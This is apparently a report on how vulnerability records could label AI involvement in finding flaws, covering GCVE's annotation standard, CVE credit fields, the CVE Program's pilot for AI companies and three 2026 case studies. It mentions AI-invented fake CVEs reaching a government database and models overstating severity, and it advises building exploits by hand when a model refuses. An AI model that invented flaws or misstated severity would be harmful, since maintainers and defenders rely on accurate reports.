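GCVE has applied the standard to its own data. GCVE (2026) publishes copies of vulnerability records with a severity estimate from VLAI, a classifier built on RoBERTa, an older type of language model. VLAI bases the estimate only on the text of the flaw's description. The annotation lists the level as "generated" and the review status as "none", and the original record stays unchanged alongside it. Dulaunoy advises readers to treat such an unreviewed estimate as a hint for triage, not as an authoritative assessment.

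This is a useful but easy demonstration, because the organisation that runs the model also writes the label and has no reason to hide anything. An annotation is also only a claim by whoever wrote it. GCVE tells readers to treat the fields as signals about origin and trust, not as guarantees, and Dulaunoy lists conformance tests for the standard as future work.

### A label on the record is not a label on the discovery

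BCP-05-X-01 covers AI used to create, enrich or analyse vulnerability information, so a GNA can follow it fully without revealing how anyone found the flaw. This is its main problem for anyone who wants to count AI-discovered flaws.

Two versions of the image-library case show the difference between using AI to find a flaw and using it to write the record. In the first, a model finds the flaw on its own and an analyst writes the record by hand, so the GNA can truthfully set `ai_level` to none. In the second, a researcher finds the flaw after a week of reading code and a model writes the whole record, so the correct level is "generated". Someone who used this field to count AI discoveries would miss the first flaw and wrongly include the second.

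A GNA could still mention in the free-text description that a model found the flaw, or invent a tag, since the standard allows custom tags where no suitable term exists. But different GNAs would invent different tags, and the results would be about as hard to count as CVE credits are now. A better solution would be a second set of fields for discovery, with its own level, model and source. The format would hardly need to change, but someone would have to define "assisted" for a vulnerability search, which is harder than defining it for a paragraph of text.

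### What CVE and OSV records can already hold

The CVE format comes closer to describing discovery, although nobody designed it with language models in mind. A CNA can list a model in a credit of type "tool", or mention it in the free text of a human finder's credit, as in the Calif.io example. Tool credits are much easier to count, provided somebody keeps a list of which names are language models and which are fuzzers.

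The format also has a `source` object for information about who discovered or researched the flaw. CNAs commonly use it for the identifier of the original advisory and for a value called `discovery`. The values in use do not describe the method of discovery, although the object sounds like the right place for a label. Of the 303 records in Syed's advisory sample, 249 had the value "UNKNOWN", 28 had "EXTERNAL", and 26 had no value. "EXTERNAL" means that somebody outside the vendor found the flaw, whether by hand, with a fuzzer or with an AI model. Many of the records marked "UNKNOWN" also link to an advisory that names the reporter, so the information was available but nobody had copied it into the `source` object.

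OSV, a format for recording flaws in open-source packages, has a credits list with a name, contact details and a type for each entry. A publisher could name a model there too, but it would be just as hard to recognise as AI.

| Place in the record | How the flaw was found | How the record was made | What a program can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE credit of type "tool" | Can name the model | Not covered | The type, but not whether the tool is AI |
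| Free text in a CVE credit | Can describe AI's part in any words | Not intended for this | Only the wording |
| `discovery` in a CVE record | In practice, inside or outside the vendor | Not covered | A short value, often "UNKNOWN" |
| Custom CVE field | Anything the CNA chooses | Anything the CNA chooses | Only names and values that CNAs agree on |
| OSV credits | Can name the model | Not covered | Name, contact and type |
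| GCVE BCP-05-X-01 | Only in free text or a custom tag | Level, review, model and source | Nearly everything |

A CNA that wants to disclose AI discovery today should use the "tool" credit and write the model's full name. This requires no permission or new software. If many CNAs did this consistently, one shared list of AI tools would be enough to count the credits. A credit would still not show whether the model did most of the search or only suggested where to look.

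### Proposals for new fields

Nobody seems to have formally proposed a field for AI involvement in the CVE or OSV formats. The closest proposal is a general change to CVE records that would make such a field easier to add. The draft *RFD-0000* (Jacobs, January 2026) would replace the metrics and tags sections with a new "assertions" section. Each kind of assertion would have its own versioned definition, so the CVE Program could support a new scoring system without revising the core format.

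An AI label could be one of those definitions, although Jay Jacobs's draft is not about AI. He wrote it for version 6 or later of the format, and CNAs currently use version 5. The public request to adopt it, *RFD for Assertion Framework* (jayjacobs), is still open.

GCVE has also publicly asked the CVE format's maintainers how to add its own field, `gcveMetadata`. The main reason it gave was to let GCVE publishers use existing CNA software. An official field could also carry the AI annotations, which GCVE keeps in a custom field for now.

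The CVE Program has mostly discussed AI as a tool for writing records. In one set of *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, board members wanted guidelines for organisations that add AI-generated content to records. They thought the programme should first define a good record, because people had also produced plenty of data of uneven quality. Another set of minutes ends by disclosing that Microsoft Teams Copilot wrote the first draft and that the programme reviewed and edited it. This disclosure covers the tool, the task and the human review, which is most of what a GCVE annotation contains.

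Participants in the CVE Program's July forum ranked the record format among the areas most in need of work. They did not clearly agree on how far wider changes should go, and some preferred stability because resources were limited. The programme's notes from the day include no proposal for an AI label.

The CVE Program's pilot for frontier AI companies does not require a label either. A participating company must provide reproducible evidence and propose a fix where feasible, but it need not credit its model in the record. Using the assigning CNA's name as a label would miss many cases, because a participant may not assign an identifier if the product's maker is itself a CNA. Mozilla is a CNA, so flaws that Anthropic's models find in Firefox appear under Mozilla's name. Firefox accounted for 28 of the 40 records on VulnCheck's list.

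Outsiders may eventually be able to add what a CNA left out. GCVE is drafting a practice, BCP-11, for community additions to existing CVE records. In July it set up a separate GNA for these additions, whose identifiers match the CVE identifiers. Someone who read in a research paper that a model had found a flaw could publish that fact alongside the CVE record, without appearing to speak for the CNA. The draft is at an early stage and covers corrections and references in general, so this use is only a possibility.

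### The objection that optional fields stay empty

A new field is useful only if people fill it in, and the credits field is a discouraging precedent. Syed (2026) reported in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, an August post to a security mailing list, that GitHub's records left out credits. Kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that most CNAs also leave them out, which they are free to do because the field is optional. One reason, he wrote, was "the amount of squabbling that ensues" when anyone tries to fill it in. Syed conceded that a CNA with empty credits is following the rules, and that the squabbling is a reason not to make the field mandatory.

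Optional fields need not stay empty. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation filled in credits, with several types of role, on all 18 of its records in Syed's advisory sample. It used cvelib, a free command-line program that Red Hat's security team maintains. GitHub's CVE records lack credits, but GitHub already holds the same information, sorted into roles modelled on the CVE format.

The format therefore does not prevent GitHub from completing the field, but the work of changing a large publishing system might. In March 2023 a GitHub employee explained that adding credits to its exported advisory files would have made a project two to three times as much work, so the team had left them out for the time being. The employee was discussing GitHub's OSV files, not its CVE records, and Syed did not measure the work required for either. Eighteen records are also far fewer than the thousands that GitHub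 publishes in a year. The Erlang example shows that a willing CNA can complete the field with little effort, but not that a large one would find it equally easy.

Whether an AI label would fare better than credits depends on what the label records. A program that uses a model to write part of a record can add the label itself, as GCVE's severity tool does. The Erlang foundation's records already name the software that produced them, probably automatically. A label for how a flaw was found is harder to add, because the CNA knows only what the finder tells it. Someone would have to ask on the report form, store the answer and pass it on. Django's team already asks, so it would only need to get the reporter's permission and include the answer in the advisory.

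Listing a model as the finder of a flaw invites an argument about whether the credit belongs to the model, its maker or the person who directed it. A separate label might also avoid some of these disputes by recording only the method and leaving attribution to the credits.

Even a field left blank in some records would be useful if readers could tell what a blank meant. Syed points out that missing credits can mean that no outsider was involved, that the reporter declined credit, or that nobody recorded it. GCVE's standard improves on this by letting a publisher state that no AI was used. But it has no value for "unknown" or "declined to answer", and a CNA that received a report from a stranger would often need one of those.

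A discovery label would also have to be kept when records are copied into the NVD, which drops credits even when a CNA supplies them. Syed said he would raise this in NIST's consultation on the future of the database, open until 13 October according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database* (2026). If NIST doesn't add a suitable field, people who want to count AI-discovered flaws will have to use the original CVE records.

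## The case for judging the evidence and leaving the origin out

Few people have argued outright that finders should keep quiet about using AI. Of the 281 AI policies that Hora and colleagues classified, 13 state that contributors need not disclose it. More often, a project or foundation tells finders what evidence to send but doesn't require them to disclose AI use. The reasoning is that a flaw is real or not regardless of who found it, so a maintainer needs a working reproducer, a person who has checked the finding, and someone who will answer questions.

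### Evidence that works for any finder

If the image library from the first section crashes on a malformed file, it crashes the same way whether a student, a fuzzer or a language model produced the file. The maintainer can confirm the crash by running the reproducer. Unlike a statement about AI use, this check doesn't depend on the reporter's honesty or memory.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, puts most of the work on the finder in its guidance, *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026). Finders should give their scanners the project's threat model, which describes the attacks it tries to prevent, so that they don't report flaws that are out of scope. Their AI agents should write and test a complete proof of concept. If the model refuses to build an exploit, the finder has to build it by hand. The finder must also verify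 that the result is a vulnerability and not just a bug, and reports without a proof of concept get low priority. The guidance assumes that finders use AI, but its requirements would suit any report.

Acceptance by a sceptical maintainer is a further test of a finding. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* reports that the finders chose OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, partly because its maintainers are hard to convince. The maintainers reject many reports outright and fix other issues quietly, without a CVE identifier, so the finders could treat acceptance as a benchmark they did not control. The finders have an interest in making the test sound difficult, but their reasoning holds because the maintainers could judge each flaw without knowing that an AI system had found it.

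Such checks matter because the CVE catalogue does not guarantee that anyone has done them. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the software security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws had still reached the US government's database. A label disclosing AI use could have warned readers about these entries, but if AI had also written up the one real flaw, all 55 would have carried the same label. Requiring a working reproducer would have separated the real flaw from the invented ones.

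A reproducer can also mislead, for instance by triggering a harmless crash that the report presents as an attack. Supporters of this approach therefore want a person to validate the finding and remain reachable as well. Both requirements are also reasonable for reporters who have never used a language model.

### What a duty to disclose costs honest reporters

Telling the truth about AI use can put a reporter at a disadvantage. Nearly half of the policies Hora and colleagues found on AI in issues, bug reports or security forbid its use, so a reporter who admits to it there may have the report rejected without consideration. A finder who tells the Linux kernel's developers that AI identified a bug gives up the embargo. Someone who lies avoids these consequences unless a maintainer notices, yet careless or dishonest reporters are the ones maintainers most want to identify.

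Prejudice against AI-assisted reports has sometimes been reasonable, because there were periods when nearly all of them were bad. But their reputation changes more slowly than the models do. While AI-assisted reports to curl were improving, a careful reporter who disclosed AI use could still be distrusted because of other people's bad reports.

Legal uncertainty may also make researchers reluctant to disclose AI use. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reports that none of ten US state bills on frontier AI contains a safe harbour (legal protection for good-faith work) for AI-assisted security research. One of them, Michigan's HB 4668, lists a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" among the critical risks that large AI developers must plan for. The bills regulate developers, not researchers, so they don't make it an offence to tell a maintainer about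 AI use. But researchers who are unsure how others will read such phrases have some reason not to put AI use in writing, and Disclose.io expects a chilling effect on research.

These drawbacks matter most when disclosure is compulsory and affects how the maintainer treats the report, and much less when it is an optional credit that the finder approves after the fix is out.

### When almost every answer is yes

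A formula from information theory shows how much a yes-or-no question like curl's can still reveal as AI use spreads. Let *s* be the share of reports that involve AI. If everyone answers truthfully, the average information in an answer is

H(*s*) = −*s* log₂ *s* − (1 − *s*) log₂(1 − *s*)

measured in bits, where one bit is what the toss of a fair coin reveals. When half of all reports involve AI, an answer carries one full bit. At 95% it carries about 0.29 bits and at 99% about 0.08. This is also the most that the answer can reveal about anything else, including whether the flaw is real.

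False answers make the problem worse. Suppose 5% of reporters who used AI answer no, by mistake or on purpose, and everyone else answers truthfully. If half of 1,000 reports involve AI, there will be 525 noes, 25 of them (about 5%) false. If 990 of the reports involve AI, there will be about 60 noes, roughly 50 of them false. A "no" would then usually be wrong, even though 95% of AI users had told the truth. A public label that researchers used to pick out flaws found without AI would become unreliable in the same way.

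How far this argument applies depends on the project. AI use may be nearly universal in curl, but Liu and colleagues' figure of 8.3% suggests that it is still far from universal in many projects, even if the true share is higher.

The argument also applies only to yes-or-no disclosure. If every reporter used AI but they were split evenly among four tools, naming the tool would provide two bits of information. Asking which tasks the AI did, as Django's team does, would help in the same way. For someone studying how people find flaws, a rise in yeses from 8% to 99% would be an important result, even if a maintainer learned almost nothing from each additional yes.

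### The CVE Program's pilot for AI companies

The most detailed evidence requirements come from the CVE Program's pilot for frontier AI companies that want to assign CVE identifiers to flaws they find in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that in April, before the pilot, Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA said AI companies should be better represented in the programme. Johannes Kaspar Clos of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, said he would welcome them as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). By April, 18,247 CVE records had appeared in 2026, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025.

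Suppose one of these companies' models finds the flaw in the image library. Under the pilot's terms, the company has to provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate the finding. It should check the severity where practical, classify the weakness, and identify the product by its repository or download.

Before assigning an identifier, the company must check whether it is entitled to. It may not assign one if the library's maker is a CNA, or if the CVE Program's partner list names the maker under another CNA. If the library's security policy names a different CNA, the company must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible. It must also check for duplicates, and ask the supervising body when the scope is unclear.

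If none of this rules the company out, it contacts the maintainers and tells them they can choose any CNA. If no other CNA has assigned an identifier and published a record after 72 hours, the company can do both. The company should also answer reasonable questions about alternatives and propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one. It should not assign an identifier if the flaw is reachable only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation.

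These requirements address problems that a label would not. A tested finding with a patch helps a maintainer more than a bare finding and the name of a model. The proposed fix is especially useful because it shifts some of the repair work to the company that created that work.

But two of the requirements are weaker than they look. The CVE Program does not define human validation, so an employee who runs the reproducer once and a specialist who spends a day tracing the cause could both meet it. And 72 hours is very little time for a volunteer, less than half the week that kernel developers can hold back a finished fix. The pilot also requires companies to notify maintainers before publication and minimize exposure of unfixed flaws, which should discourage them from publishing as soon as the 72 hours are up, but it does not set a longer minimum wait.

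The pilot doesn't require labels for flaws found by AI or for AI used to prepare the record. But the CVE Program recommends language models for some of that preparation, and suggests that companies have a model propose mitigations and attempt an SSVC analysis, a method for deciding how urgently to act on a flaw. One record could therefore include a flaw that a model found, a mitigation that a model proposed and a priority that a model suggested, with nothing to distinguish them from human work.

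The CVE Program gives no reason for leaving labels out, and a company can still name its model in the credits field, so the omission does not show that the program opposes labels. According to the board minutes of 5 August, the pilot adds expectations for participants but does not change the general rules for CNAs, under which credits are optional.

Credit is also still under discussion. On 19 August the CVE Program's board decided to set up a small group to look at scope, duplicates and credit in AI-enabled discovery, and to recommend changes or confirm that none were needed. The minutes of the next meeting, on 2 September, do not mention the group's findings.

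The pilot is to run for six months and end with a formal review of its outcomes, risks, workload and value to users of CVE records. The CVE Program appears not to have published that review by early December 2026. It has not given a start date, but if the pilot began around August, when news of OpenAI's and Anthropic's temporary status came out, it will run into early 2027. It is not yet known whether the requirements produce better records or whether companies follow them.

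Some maintainers are willing to accept reports that no human has validated. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's OSS Scanner, the service behind curl's batch of 45 claims, sends unreviewed model-generated reports to projects that opt in. This is compatible with the pilot, which governs CVE assignment and not private reports, but it complicates the idea that the origin can be left out. Projects can agree to receive unreviewed reports only because they know in advance that a model wrote them and that nobody checked them.

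### What practitioners asked for in July 2026

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's 30 July online forum on AI-enabled discovery. In a live poll, 49% of participants said they worked on receiving and validating reports, and 44% on assigning or publishing CVE records. The organisers treated the poll as a trial for a broader survey, so it is better evidence of these participants' difficulties than of opinion across the field.

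They complained most about the amount of checking. Some had seen the number of reports grow tenfold or more, with many duplicates and ordinary bugs presented as vulnerabilities. Several said that obvious slop was disappearing and that wrong reports now looked professional. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA wanted researchers to confirm their findings and prepare a credible proof of concept before submitting. He also warned that models can overstate severity and that automated triage can fail without warning or be manipulated.

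Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented MINT, a program his team is developing to do some of this checking without asking reporters whether they used AI. It checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist in the project, assesses the report's quality and severity in that project's context, and then writes a summary for a person to validate. A report that cites an invented function fails the first check whether a person or a model made it up.

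Duplicates are harder to deal with, because a duplicate report can be entirely correct. Ken Williams of Broadcom, a chip and software maker, said companies may find a flaw internally and then receive an outside report of it months later. A reproducer can help a maintainer match the two reports, but someone still has to compare them.

Other speakers focused more on what happens after a flaw is confirmed. Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued that only a small fraction of published CVEs need urgent action, and that people should measure exploitation and repair instead of counting records. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation asked organisations that depend on open-source software to contribute expertise, patches and tools. Open-source maintainers reported that automation had saved them little manual work, whereas researchers were more positive about it.

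Participants also wanted better product names and identifiers in CVE records, so that companies could tell whether a flaw affected them. CISA addressed data quality in a white paper that September. However, Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical because the paper did not cover software identifiers and CISA had not released baseline metrics.

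The CVE Program's notes record no requests for a label on AI-found flaws and no objections to one. The requests they do record are therefore better evidence of priorities than of opinions on labels, since people with large backlogs wanted help with those first. However, some respondents mentioned a need for separate queues for AI-submitted reports, which a project can run only if reporters say they used AI or somebody guesses.

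### What a reproducer cannot show

Evidence can show whether a particular flaw is real, but not how people are finding flaws in general. A set of 1,000 CVE records, each with a perfect reproducer, would look the same whether AI systems had found 10 of the flaws or 900. Requiring stricter evidence would make the total more reliable by removing false entries, but it would not show how many of the flaws AI had found.

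In the OpenSSL case, the maintainers could confirm all twelve flaws from the technical evidence, but readers know that AI found all of them only because the finders said so. Without such statements, researchers have to look for AI's effect indirectly, as Ben Edwards of Empirical Security did at the forum using CNAs' publication rates.

Filtering reports by their evidence also takes more work than it used to. Participants in the forum said their new tasks include checking AI-generated proofs of concept, some of which fail. Even when reports come with working reproducers, reviewing many of them takes time, as curl's maintainers found in 2026.

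It would make sense for most projects to judge the evidence first and ask about AI afterwards. Once a maintainer has confirmed or rejected a report, the finder's answer can no longer prejudice the decision, and the finder has less reason to hide AI use. The answers could still show which tools produce good findings, and a CNA could add them to the CVE record with the finder's permission. The Linux kernel is an exception, because its developers need to know about AI use before they decide whether to keep a bug secret.

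Asking late would not make people answer honestly or tell them clearly what counts as AI assistance. The question would be easiest for the companies in the CVE Program's pilot, which know when their own models found a flaw and already have to document the finding. It would be harder for an individual who moved back and forth between reading code and questioning a chatbot.

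## What counts as AI involvement

A question about AI use is only useful if finders who did the same work give the same answer and readers with the same facts choose the same label. This is difficult when a single label has to cover which task the AI did, how much of it the AI did, how far a person directed and checked the work, and which model and harness were used.

Three flaws from spring 2026 are good test cases because there is much more public information about how each was discovered than the official credit gives. Most of this information comes from the finders' employers, which sell AI models or security products and so have a reason to emphasise the AI's part.

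### ActiveMQ: "80% Claude"

Apache ActiveMQ is a program that passes messages between other programs. CVE-2026-34197, a flaw in it that went unnoticed for 13 years, lets an attacker who can log in run commands on the server. Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai reported it on 22 March 2026. The ActiveMQ project credited him as the finder in its advisory and did not mention AI.

In *10 Minutes with Claude*, Sunkavally (2026) gave most of the credit to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, calling the result "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". He always has Claude take a first pass at source code, with light prompting and a live target on which it can test its findings. In this case, a couple of basic prompts were enough for Claude to work out in ten minutes how an attacker could combine several features that were harmless separately. He thinks this would have taken him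 about a week.

Sunkavally credited Claude with 80% of the work, but it is hard to say what that figure measures. It can't be time, because Claude took ten minutes, which would leave Sunkavally two and a half minutes for everything else, including the report. If he meant importance or effort, another researcher could do identical work and put the figure at 50% or 95%.

Sunkavally did some of his work before Claude started, although "gift-wrapping" also suggests that the human part came at the end. He chose the program and set up the target. In many projects, he starts with a prompt that lists the types of flaw to look for and four types to ignore. He also decides which findings to report, and many of Claude's don't seem to him worth a CVE identifier.

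Other writers gave Claude different degrees of credit, although they all relied on Sunkavally's account. Help Net Security's *Claude helps researcher dig up decade-old Apache ActiveMQ RCE vulnerability (CVE-2026-34197)* (2026) describes Claude as a helper in its headline, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Discovers Apache ActiveMQ Bug Hidden for 13 Years* describes it as the discoverer. Garrity (2026) wrote in *The First CVE Wave* that Sunkavally discovered the flaw "with the assistance of Claude". The flaw would count as AI-discovered under Liu and colleagues' definitions, since Claude identified it first.

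### FreeBSD: a person "using Claude"

CVE-2026-4747 is a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let attackers take over certain file servers. In its advisory of 26 March, FreeBSD (2026) credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The CVE record, which GCVE (2026) republishes, lists the whole phrase as a single credit of type "finder", with no separate "tool" credit. The note accompanying the code change, FreeBSD's *rpcsec_gss* (2026), lists only Carlini as the reporter.

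Carlini's private report was more informative than any of these. In the email, which appears in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, he told FreeBSD's developers that he had used a language model to find the bug but had validated it and written the email himself. He had also reproduced the attack on a fresh machine. In a few sentences, he separated finding, checking and writing more clearly than most disclosure forms do.

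Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (7 April 2026) that Anthropic's new model had "fully autonomously identified and then exploited" the same flaw, by which they meant that no human took part in the discovery or exploitation after the initial request. Anthropic's entry for the flaw also names Claude as the discoverer.

These statements can all be true even though Carlini is credited, because "fully autonomously" describes the search, while the credit also reflects what people did before and after it. Carlini's team pointed the model at FreeBSD and ran it in a harness they had built. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and then separate copies each searched a different file. A final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and important. The main prompt was little more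 than a request to find a vulnerability, but the harness supplied a search plan that a person might otherwise have given step by step.

The credit also leaves out which Claude model Carlini used. Three days after the advisory, the security firm Calif asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write an exploit for the published flaw, and it produced two that worked. Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell (CVE-2026-4747)* describes the flaw as "both discovered and exploited by an AI", so Calif took "using Claude" to mean that Claude had found it. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* later questioned whether Mythos Preview, a newer model than Opus 4.6, had done what Anthropic claimed. According to an update to that post, Carlini confirmed by email that he had used Mythos Preview to find the flaw. Naming the model in the advisory would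 have settled that part of the dispute from the start.

Anthropic has published fuller labels for other flaws. *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, about a flaw in an encryption library, names Mythos Preview as the discoverer and Calif as the firm that triaged and reported the finding. It also warns that nobody had yet reproduced the flaw by running the software. But its acknowledgement uses Anthropic's standard wording, which credits the company's own security team with the triage. Both teams may have contributed, but the entry doesn't make clear which team checked what.

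### OpenSSL: only people's names

CVE-2026-28386 can crash programs that use the encryption library OpenSSL, but only under unusual conditions. OpenSSL (2026) credited Stanislav Fort and Pavel Kohout of the security company AISLE with reporting it on 6 January and writing the fix. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it independently on 10 March. The advisory names no AI system for any of the three.

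In *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, Fort says the company's autonomous AI system discovered an OpenSSL flaw that he later lists as "Discovered by Stanislav Fort and Pavel Kohout". He also says that when an OpenSSL advisory credits an AISLE researcher with a fix, AISLE's system generated the patch and the maintainers accepted it with little or no change. Someone reading only the advisory would have no reason to suspect that AI generated the patch.

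Nobody has publicly settled how Gaynor found the flaw. Fort guesses that he was "likely using Mythos", but Fort works for a competitor and gives no evidence. Anthropic (2026) does not include the flaw in its public list of CVEs from its AI disclosure programme, as updated on 2 November. The list includes a later OpenSSL flaw, which Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2 · openssl/openssl* credits Claude with finding. Anthropic may have left out the earlier flaw because AISLE had reported it first, so the omission doesn't show that Gaynor worked by hand.

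Even the people's roles are uncertain. GCVE (2026)'s copy of the CVE record lists all three as both reporters and developers of the fix, but OpenSSL's advisory credits Gaynor only with the second report.

### Two scales, several answers

The levels in GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026) describe AI's role in writing a vulnerability record, not in discovering the vulnerability. The public accounts do not cover how the CNAs wrote these three records, so the grades below apply the levels to the discoveries by analogy.

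The other scale comes from picoclaw, an open-source project whose rules Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, quote in their study of 118 AI policies. Everyone who proposes a code change to picoclaw must choose one of three levels:

- fully AI-generated: AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it
- mostly AI-generated: AI produced the draft, and the contributor made significant modifications
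- mostly human-written: the contributor led, and AI provided suggestions or nothing at all

| Discovery | Impression from the advisory | GCVE level, using all public accounts | picoclaw level, using all public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveMQ | A person found it | Assisted or generated | Mostly or fully AI-generated |
| FreeBSD | A person found it with Claude's help | Generated, or possibly assisted | Fully AI-generated |
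| OpenSSL, by AISLE | Two people found it | Generated, if Fort's account is right | Fully AI-generated, if Fort's account is right |
| OpenSSL, by Gaynor | One person found it | Unknown | Unknown |

The ActiveMQ case is the most worrying for anyone who wants a standard label, because readers can disagree about which label fits even though the finder was open about his work. GCVE's scale is ambiguous here because work counts as "assisted" if a human remained the primary author *or* decision-maker. Sunkavally made the decisions, so "assisted" fits, but Claude did most of the finding after very little human input, so "generated" fits too. On picoclaw's scale, someone who goes by the 80% would choose "mostly AI-generated", while someone who thinks that packaging a finding doesn't modify it would choose "fully".

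The disagreement in the FreeBSD and OpenSSL cases comes mainly from missing facts. "Using Claude" could describe any of picoclaw's levels, and someone who read only OpenSSL's advisory would probably assume AI had played no part. More disclosure would fix this, but the ActiveMQ case requires a different question.

AISLE and Gaynor found the same OpenSSL flaw two months apart, perhaps by quite different methods, so each discovery needs its own label for AI involvement rather than one label for the flaw.

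Both scales have gaps too. picoclaw's lowest level covers both light AI use and none. Its highest assumes the contributor has reviewed the work, so unreviewed model output has no level. This matters because human checking varies a lot even within one programme. By early November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them without the independent check that outside security firms gave the rest.

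### Whether to credit the tool

Security researchers used automated tools long before language models. These include fuzzers, as well as static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. CNAs can credit both under the "tool" role. Carlini and colleagues similarly write that a fuzzer called Syzkaller identified a Linux flaw in November 2024, without mentioning who ran it.

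There is no settled convention for crediting Claude. GCVE's *Contributors* page lists people "using Claude from Anthropic" and people "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research", as well as "Claude and Ada Logics" and "Anthropic (automated discovery using Claude)". These phrases are poor evidence that the work differed, even though some make Claude sound like a tool and others like a colleague. Credits to the same person also vary. VulnCheck's list has "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" for the FreeBSD flaw but "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" for a wolfSSL flaw two weeks later. Anthropic also includes the wolfSSL flaw among its AI programme's findings.

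The maintainers of ClickHouse, a database system, make disclosure of AI use optional and compare AI to a code editor, an operating system or a keyboard. That comparison is weak for vulnerability research, because a keyboard doesn't affect which flaw a researcher finds. A fuzzer is a better comparison, but it typically produces only an input that causes a crash, which a person then has to explain. In these cases AI also wrote an exploit and a patch, so even crediting it as a "tool" understates what it did.

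A better objection to crediting a model is that credit rewards people and identifies who is responsible for a finding. A model has no career to advance, and a maintainer with a question about the report needs a person to answer it. Crediting a model also advertises its maker, an objection Linux kernel developers have raised.

The objection about responsibility is to naming the model *instead of* a person. CNAs can avoid this by crediting each in a separate entry. For the FreeBSD flaw, Carlini could be the "reporter" and Claude Mythos Preview the "tool". "Reporter" is accurate no matter who or what found the flaw first, although some researchers will understandably want to be called finders. Naming the model still advertises it, but that seems a minor drawback compared with the benefit of knowing which model was involved.

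### Where the threshold could sit

Sixty of the 118 policies that Hora and Robbes studied require people to disclose AI use, and four explicitly do not. The policies differ on how much use counts. The maintainers of the code formatter Biome ask contributors to disclose any kind of AI assistance. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a program for building documentation sites, ask for disclosure only when AI generated "a significant portion" of the code, and the maintainers of the website generator Hugo ask for it when AI generated "a substantial part". Hora and Robbes consider such words too vague to guide contributors.

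"Any use" is the easiest threshold to understand, but it includes spelling corrections, and nearly everyone may soon meet it. "Substantial use" excludes trivial help but leaves each reporter to decide what is substantial. Suppose a researcher asks a model about twenty suspicious functions, learns that all twenty are safe, and then finds a flaw in the twenty-first by hand. The model saved days of work but did not find the flaw, so the researcher could honestly say that the AI use was substantial or that it wasn't.

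Another possible test is whether the finder would have missed the flaw without AI. This is close to what people who measure uplift want to know, but it requires guessing what would have happened. It would also give an odd result for ActiveMQ, where Sunkavally might not have to disclose anything because he thinks he could have done the work by hand in about a week.

A disclosure threshold would work better if it were based on tasks. Finders would disclose AI use if a model was the first to point to the flaw, or if it wrote a reproducer, exploit, fix or passage of text that they send to someone else. They would not have to mention autocompletion, corrected grammar or general questions about a programming language.

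Some cases would still be hard to classify. If a person notices a crash and a model then works out that an attacker could exploit it, the person found the bug but the model recognised that it was a vulnerability. The form should let finders answer "both" and explain in a sentence.

### Five questions for each discovery

The following questions draw on the cases and rules above, but no project appears to use them as a set. They ask what the finder did or saw, and avoid percentages and words like "assisted". Finders should be able to answer "unknown" or decline to answer. If two teams find the same flaw separately, each should answer for its own work.

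| Question | Possible answers | The FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What first pointed to the flaw? | A person, a language model, another tool, or a combination | A language model |
| What did a model write? | Reproducer or exploit, report, fix, database record, none of these | The exploit, but not the report, which Carlini wrote |
| What did a person choose before the search? | The program, the part of the code, the type of flaw, a specific suspicion | The program, while the model ranked the files |
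| What did a person check before reporting? | Nothing, the text, the reproducer, the cause in the code | Carlini reproduced the attack on a fresh machine |
| Which model and harness did the finder use? | Model name and version, with a short description of the harness | Claude Mythos Preview, with separate copies searching different files |

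## Whether people disclose, and what happens when they do

A researcher who could answer all five questions may still prefer not to, because disclosing AI use can bring suspicion or extra work. Usually nobody else can check the answers. Individuals therefore have a reason to understate their AI use, while companies that sell AI have a reason to overstate it because it is good publicity.

### What a reporter gains and loses

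Saying yes when a project like curl asks about AI use can lead to a round of follow-up questions, and under the Linux kernel's rule an AI-found bug loses its embargo. Some maintainers go further. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 maintainers about AI-generated contributions for *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. One said of pull requests (proposed code changes), "If it looks like it is AI-generated, we will just close the PR". Contributors who hear that will be tempted to remove signs of AI even from good work.

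A small calculation captures the choice. Let *c* be what disclosure costs the reporter in trouble and *b* what it brings in goodwill or publicity. Let *d* be the chance that somebody discovers hidden AI use, and *f* the penalty that follows. A purely self-interested reporter discloses only if

*b* + *d* × *f* > *c*

Many people tell the truth without making this calculation, but it shows where the pressure comes from. For most people, *b* is small because few others read a private report, and *d* is small because a careful reporter leaves few traces.

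For an AI company, *b* can be very large. A model that finds a 17-year-old flaw makes the news, and only the company's staff know how much people helped it. The calculation then favours overstating AI's role.

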